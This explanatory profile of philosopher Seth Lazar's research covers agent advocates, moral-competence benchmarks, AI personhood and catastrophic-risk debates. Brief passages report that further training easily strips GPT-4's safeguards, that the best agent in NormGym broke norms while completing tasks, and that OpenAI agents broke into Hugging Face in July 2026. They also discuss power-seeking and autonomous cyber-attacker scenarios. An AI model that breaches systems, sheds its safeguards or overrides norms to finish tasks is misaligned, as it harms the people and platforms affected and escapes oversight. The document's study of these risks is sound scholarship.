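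The point about governing is more convincing than the point about scale. A soft-drink company also affects billions of people slightly, and nobody thinks its customers should elect the board. A platform differs because it settles disputes between its users. It is unclear, though, who should authorise a platform with users in nearly every country. In the Generally Intelligent interview, Lazar leans towards people within each country who have the proper authority, which would mean many sets of rules for one network.

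The lectures will also become a book, with the four discussants' comments and Lazar's response. Its current title is probably *The Algorithmic City: Power, Justice, and AI*, which appears in his curriculum vitae. The preprint and a MINT Lab biography, both older, use *Connected by Code: How AI Structures, and Governs, the Ways We Relate*. The curriculum vitae lists the book as under contract with Oxford University Press, with the final manuscript submitted and a date of 2026.

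### Agents that work for their users

A language model agent is an AI system that uses a language model to take actions, such as operating software, to reach a goal. Lazar expects these agents to become "universal intermediaries", standing between people and almost everything they do online. If he is right, whoever controls them will have more of the power he describes than any platform has now.

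*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that, by default, AI agents will be controlled by the big platform companies, or by firms such as OpenAI that hope to join them. These companies have the users, the data and billions of dollars of investment to recoup. Today's recommendation systems use statistics to nudge large populations slightly, and usually do little harm to any one person. An agent that had handled someone's email, shopping and reading for years would know that person as well as a close friend does, and could steer them far more precisely. Anyone who switched to a rival would lose everything their old agent had learned.

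Their alternative is the agent advocate, which acts only for its user and runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could merge feeds from several social networks, or set up a group chat between people on different messaging services. It could also read a paid article, decide whether it was worth the price, and provably forget it if it wasn't.

Kapoor and colleagues think this needs public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. They think it also needs competition rules that stop platforms from shutting the agents out, and common technical standards. The standards would include credentials for tracing an agent to someone accountable and clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud and collusion.

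They admit that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and that a company building advocates might later turn them into platform agents. But they point out that agents can get round the network effects that defeated earlier rivals, since one person can leave a platform's app without losing contact with everyone on it. The politics looks harder, because their plan depends on regulators forcing platforms to let the agents in, and they think the United States is unlikely to start regulating platforms. The clearinghouses would also set and enforce rules, so by Lazar's own tests someone would have to authorise them.

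### Testing moral competence

Lazar also warned in the Generally Intelligent interview that agents serving only their users would pursue the user's interest "and damn everybody else". Standards and clearinghouses might catch some of the harm, but it would be better if the agent could recognise other people's claims for itself. The lab calls this ability normative competence, which means recognising the reasons that bear on an action and acting on them. Lazar thinks language models have made it a practical goal. Researchers can now state moral concepts in words instead of having to turn them into mathematics before a machine can use them.

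*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) is the lab's main study of the subject so far. It argues that most tests of AI ethics already pick out what matters for the model, which is the hard part. A typical test story leaves out irrelevant detail, uses loaded words such as "steal", and asks for a verdict. The researchers wanted to know whether models could find what matters in a messier story.

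Six language models and a group of lay people read short moral stories. They answered questions about which features mattered morally, how much each mattered and why, what to conclude, and what else they would need to know. Other lay people then assessed the answers by comparing them in pairs. The first experiment used twelve stories from published datasets and 590 assessors. Four models did better than the humans at identifying the relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any question.

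The second experiment had 586 assessors and used twelve unpublished stories. The researchers removed the loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying what mattered, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as lay people.

The effects are modest, although Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. They report each model's score as log-odds against the human answers. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in the first experiment, so its answer would beat a human one about 58 per cent of the time (e^0.33 / (1 + e^0.33) ≈ 0.58). Claude's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, or from about 53 per cent to 41 per cent.

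The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several for each story but took each model's first attempt. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the drop. A change of assessors might explain some of it, since most lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second.

The result for professional philosophers is more awkward. They answered the new stories too, and the assessors rated them no better than lay people. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at this. But perhaps lay assessors can't recognise the skill when they see it, and then they are poor judges of the models as well. (OpenAI, which made GPT-4o and o1, helped to fund the study.)

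*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes examining the structure of a model's judgements without using a human baseline. The lab had recently tried something similar in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), which tests only whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another. For example, someone who would take a week's holiday over a new bicycle should not switch to the bicycle because the hotel gets better. Mazeika and colleagues had claimed in 2025 that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as the models grow.

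To test this, Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement as it becomes more desirable. GPT-5.4 passed in only 41.3 per cent of cases, and in 58.6 per cent when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, passing in 54.1 per cent of cases without reasoning and 74.3 per cent with it.

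The test is strict in that one small dip anywhere in the seven counts as a failure, but a model that always chose the same side, regardless of the improvements, would still pass. The finding that reasoning helps is more secure because it held for all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

Newer models still have trouble with norms. *NormGym*, published in November 2026, tests whether agents can work out unstated norms and follow them while doing a job. The best agent, Opus 5, completed 95.7 per cent of its tasks but did so while following the norm only 55.3 per cent of the time. This skill is closer to what an agent acting for someone would need than the ability to find what matters in a story.

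### Current projects

Normative Competence is one of three research projects on the MINT Lab's website. Governing Agents is about what norms should apply to AI agents and to the people who deal with them, and how a society can automate knowledge work without extreme inequality or destructive populism. Post-AGI Political Philosophy covers how people should live together once AI systems can do most of what humans can do with a computer.

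The lab took up that last question in July 2026 with *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), which asks whether an AI system could be a person in the political sense. Most philosophers who ask whether AI systems matter morally ask whether they are sentient, meaning roughly whether they can have experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar instead use John Rawls's account, in which a person is anyone with two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither requires sentience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person.

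Lazar and Howells-Whitaker don't think today's systems have these powers, or that the powers will emerge by themselves, but they think developers might soon be able to build them in. Philosophers could then add sentience to Rawls's definition, abandon the definition, or give artificial persons the same rights as human ones. Lazar had briefly defended abandoning it in 2023. He and Howells-Whitaker now tentatively favour accepting such systems as persons while rethinking what people and machines would owe each other, since the two exist in such different ways and have different motives for cooperating.

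Howells-Whitaker and Lazar respond to the objection that what matters is whether a machine can suffer. They argue that treating a person as *merely* sentient would be a serious wrong, and that everyone already agrees pigs are sentient, but this does little to protect them. These points show that sentience isn't enough for personhood, but not that it's unnecessary. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend the second claim with Rawls's view that a political definition should avoid disputed claims about the mind. But many citizens would find it just as contentious to share their standing with a machine that feels nothing.

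## Whom has he advised, and where has he worked since leaving the ANU?

Lazar's earliest advisory work on AI was for the American military, which already knew him as a philosopher of war. He had contributed to a US Army consultation on its code of professional ethics in 2010 and spoken at West Point in 2015. In 2018 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Defense, invited him to comment on its principles for military AI. In 2019 he made another written submission, joined a roundtable and commented on the draft principles. He was not a member of the board.

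In 2021 Lazar joined a 14-person committee that studied the ethics and governance of computing research for the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, led the committee, and the National Science Foundation commissioned the study. The committee's 150-page report, *Fostering Responsible Computing Research*, came out in 2022.

In Australia, Lazar lists submissions on the national ethics framework for AI (2019) and on human rights and technology (2020). He also contributed to rapid reports on what motivates people to use the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app (2021) and on generative AI (2023). In March 2024 an audience member at the ANU asked what he would tell the federal government, which was about to trial Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 50 agencies. *Catastrophic Risks in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a post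 by the questioner on his blog Higher Education Whisperer, reports that Lazar suggested appointing a chief AI officer to oversee the trial and funding an AI safety institute, and that he hoped officials would use Copilot only for wording letters.

### Institutes and visiting posts

Two of his posts are honorary or nonresident. He has been a distinguished research fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI since 2021. In 2024 he became a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in its Technology and International Affairs Program, according to his Carnegie profile. The MINT Lab and Carnegie had held a joint workshop on democracy and AI in 2023.

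Lazar was senior AI advisor at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, for the 2024–25 academic year. The institute asked him to bring together researchers, companies, civil society groups and policymakers to work on the risks that advanced AI poses to democracy (*Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor*, 2024). He and Katy Glenn Bass edited the project's collection of papers, *AI and Democratic Freedoms*. Contributors criticised one another's drafts at a private workshop in late 2024 and presented the finished papers at a public symposium in 2025.

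He also wrote for the institute. "Anticipatory AI Ethics" (2025) argues that ethicists should study the social effects of new AI capabilities before companies deploy them widely. In "AI Agents and Democratic Resilience" (2025), he and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argue that democracies are weaker than they have been for decades. They think AI agents might help democracies as well as harm them, but that nobody can rely on that help.

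Hong Kong University made him a visiting professor for three months in 2024–25 and held a half-day workshop on his work. In 2025 he spent six months as a visiting faculty researcher at Google DeepMind, working the equivalent of one day a week. Google was one of the companies he was writing about. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, published the same year, argues against letting big platform companies control people's AI agents.

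### Conferences and grant-making

Lazar has co-chaired the two main academic conferences on AI ethics, each time as one of four co-chairs. He co-chaired the AI, Ethics and Society conference (AIES) in 2021, where he also convened a panel on the power of platforms. He co-chaired the Fairness, Accountability and Transparency conference (FAccT) in 2022, then sat on its executive committee until 2025. Between 2021 and 2023 he directed a consortium of philosophers working on AI at the ANU, Oxford, Stanford, Toronto, Princeton and Harvard.

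FAccT mostly covers harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, but Lazar's next role brought him closer to people who worry about much larger ones. In 2024–25 he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on AI safety as an "expert recommender and speculation grantor", and he reviewed applications for the AI Safety Fund and the UK AI Safety Institute. A donor-advised fund with the Survival and Flourishing name had also given the MINT Lab a grant, so he was helping to direct money from a source that supported his own work.

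### The 2023 argument about extinction

He advised on safety grants even though he first became widely known in the debate about catastrophic AI risk as a critic. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many leading researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

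Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan disagreed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). Howard is a founder of the AI education group fast.ai, and Narayanan had responded to one of Lazar's Tanner Lectures that January. The three accepted that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely that some future system would "go rogue and wipe out humanity", but they thought other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent.

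They argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They also distrusted the executives who had signed. They wrote that throughout history the greatest dangers of technology had come from people using it to gain wealth and power, and that the regulations these executives wanted would strengthen their own position.

They then argued that if current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who had signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, harms already happening should come first. Lazar and his co-authors thought most signatories believed the danger depended on such an advance. They wanted institutions that would reduce present risks and could adapt to new ones, and they asked whether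 a democratic majority anywhere wanted anyone to build such powerful systems at all.

People who put extinction first have answers to most of this. Humanity can recover from inequality or from a badly run company, but not from extinction. If one company stopped alone, its less careful rivals would continue, so its leaders can consistently carry on while asking for rules that bind everyone. Many signatories were academics with little to gain from regulation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent, later argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that uncertainty about extreme risks is itself a reason to act on them, though he was not replying to Lazar.

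The dilemma is the weakest part of the essay because it leaves out a third possibility. A danger that is ten years away is urgent now if preparing for it takes ten years. The point about reckless and malicious people is stronger, but it doesn't count against the statement, since such people could also use AI to cause extinction. The two sides were also closer than the essay's title suggests, because Lazar and his co-authors endorsed the precautionary principle. They disagreed with the signatories mainly about how much attention extinction should get.

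### Sociotechnical AI safety

Two months later Lazar proposed a different approach to AI safety in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", which he wrote for *Science* with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to the MINT Lab's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar and Nelson oppose a narrowly technical approach and call for research on the risks of AI as part of the wider social systems in which people use it.

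That November the lab co-hosted a two-day meeting at Stanford to begin this work. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), the organisers wanted AI safety researchers to talk to people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reports that Lazar concluded that setting a goal such as "safety" takes deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power. Workshops followed in Rio de Janeiro in 2024 and on the Australian coast in 2025.

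### Agents, attackers and the 2024 lecture

By early 2024, Lazar thought that both the critics of present-day AI and those worried about extinction had a point. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, an essay first published in the magazine *Aeon*, Lazar (2024) wrote that the critics had stronger evidence. Companies had taken creative work without paying for it, relied on questionable labour practices and used a great deal of energy. He found the case for extinction risk more speculative because it often rested on a priori claims that machine intelligence has no upper limit, and on extrapolating from a few years of fast progress.

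But he now conceded, as he had not in the 2023 essay, that agents built on the next generation of language models might become autonomous cyber attackers, more dangerous to digital infrastructure than anything before them. He wrote that this would not be the rogue AI of science fiction, "but it would be pretty catastrophic".

The essay also gives a reason to be less afraid of the older scenario, in which a machine does terrible damage while pursuing a badly specified goal. Language models can handle moral concepts, so a person could tell an agent to pursue its goal without causing unreasonable harm and to ask when unsure, an instruction that no earlier AI system could have used.

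Lazar was cautious about how far this goes. Developers train a model by rating its text, which works well when the model only produces text, but an agent also takes actions. Researchers had also found that a little further training could easily remove GPT-4's safeguards. The MINT Lab's later work supports his caution, since even the best agent in its 2026 tests often broke norms while completing its tasks.

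Most of *Frontier AI Ethics* is about effects that are neither familiar nor catastrophic. For example, someone might have confided since their teens in an AI companion that runs on a company's servers. A billionaire who bought the company could instruct every companion to nudge its user's politics, and Lazar thinks this might work much better than buying a social network.

He set out his position on catastrophe more fully in a lecture, "What, if anything, should we do, now, about catastrophic AI risk?", which he gave several times in 2024. He first gave it at a MINT Lab colloquium, which ANU's *Colloquium on AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2024) dates to 12 March. He repeated it as the Scholl Lecture at Purdue University on 3 April and at Hong Kong University on 26 April, then in Rio and Mainz.

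In the abstract for the Hong Kong version of *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes the risks posed by existing systems and their incremental improvements from those that depend on a significant scientific breakthrough. He would give priority to the risks from existing systems because people have to understand a technology before they can make it safer without sacrificing too much, not because more is at stake. For hypothetical future systems, he thinks it prudent to build resilient institutions and research communities that can adapt as they learn.

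So he no longer relied on the claim that present harms are more urgent. The new argument is better, because someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than anything else can still accept it. The risks he wanted to tackle first were also much larger than before. According to Higher Education Whisperer, he told the ANU audience that feasible dangers included cyber attacks and new chemical and biological weapons, and that governments could address current and catastrophic risks together.

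The lecture's advice works if dangerous systems resemble earlier ones or arrive slowly enough for people to learn. If neither is true, the understanding comes too late. The other speakers at the colloquium disagreed about how likely that was. According to the programme in the MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024), David Thorstad argued that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself rests on unsupported assumptions about growth. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini examined the best-known argument for catastrophe, that advanced AI would seek power. He granted that other philosophers had challenged its foundations but still saw "cause for serious concern".

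### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Lazar returned to autonomous cyber attackers with Tim Dubber, a doctoral student at the MINT Lab. According to the lab's summary, their paper on military AI cyber agents argues that such weapons are a credible route to catastrophe and proposes political, legal and technical countermeasures. The catastrophe would come from armed forces deliberately deploying the agents, not from an AI going rogue.

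Lazar goes much further in his most recent statement, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a set of slides from the second half of 2026. He writes that "AGI might kill us all" and tells his audience not to play this down just because it sounds like science fiction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do what a human expert can in any field. Lazar thinks AI that behaves this way is "very close". He also thinks that by the end of the 2030s people might no longer be able to use networked computers, or AI-enabled authoritarian governments might dominate the world.

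His view has changed mainly on how much progress a runaway AI system would still require. In 2023 he and his co-authors assumed it would take a major advance beyond existing systems, which nobody could predict. He now sees "surprisingly few" barriers between AI that does science and an independent superintelligence, though he thinks such a superintelligence may need new architectures.

This also makes the lecture's distinction between incremental improvements and breakthroughs harder to apply. He lists GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as turning points, although GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were new versions of existing models. He suggests a possible fourth, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

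He has also come to disagree with two past co-authors, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject scenarios of very sudden progress. In his slides, Lazar calls it "not remotely plausible" to describe AI itself as normal, though he agrees with them that people and institutions will help determine its effects.

He still worries about power. He thinks governments could prevent extinction if they had the political will, but will probably bungle it. He also fears that they might succeed by concentrating authority so heavily that they damage liberal democracy. He therefore wants a decentralised economy of agents that answer to their users. His own argument from 2023 poses a problem for this plan, because the more people control capable agents, the more likely it is that someone reckless or malicious will misuse one. In the slides,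 he acknowledges the trade-off between improving safety and avoiding concentrated power but does not resolve it, and he asks again whether anyone ought to build AGI at all.

### The move to Johns Hopkins

Lazar prepared these slides for his new employer, the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University. The school is new and is in Washington, DC, while most of the university is in Baltimore. In June 2026 the philosophy blog Leiter Reports wrote in *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy* that he had accepted a senior offer and would start that autumn.

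The MINT Lab's website gives a much earlier date, January 2025, for the lab's move. The month looks like a placeholder, because the site also dates the essay of May 2023 to January 2023 and the Knight appointment of August 2024 to January 2024. By March 2026 the site listed Lazar as a professor at both universities, while his curriculum vitae from the same year listed him as an "incoming professor" at Johns Hopkins. He had probably agreed to go, and begun using the affiliation, some months before the blog's announcement. The best-supported start date for the job is autumn 2026.

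In October he became executive editor of *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, a new annual series with a conference in Washington. The associate editors are Jeffrey Howard of University College London and Rachel Sterken of Hong Kong University, according to Weinberg (2026) on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Ned Howells-Whitaker, Lazar's co-author on *Artificial Persons*, is assistant editor. The Cosmos Institute is running a related manuscript competition with a $10,000 prize.

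Lazar told Weinberg that philosophers are less involved in the debate about AI than they should be, partly because so many who work on it have had to work alone. He considers the conference especially important now that an AI system can produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one attempt. He thinks philosophical progress involves more than accumulating true claims, so a series that only published papers would miss part of it.

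Lazar may also be a research scientist at Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded in 2026. Resolution looks for theoretical reasons to be confident, before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, that it will be safe. The only source for Lazar's post there is a profile on the news site Digg. His Johns Hopkins University profile does not mention it, and he is not among the seven people named in Resolution's founding announcement. He could have joined later, since Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* advertises for research scientists.
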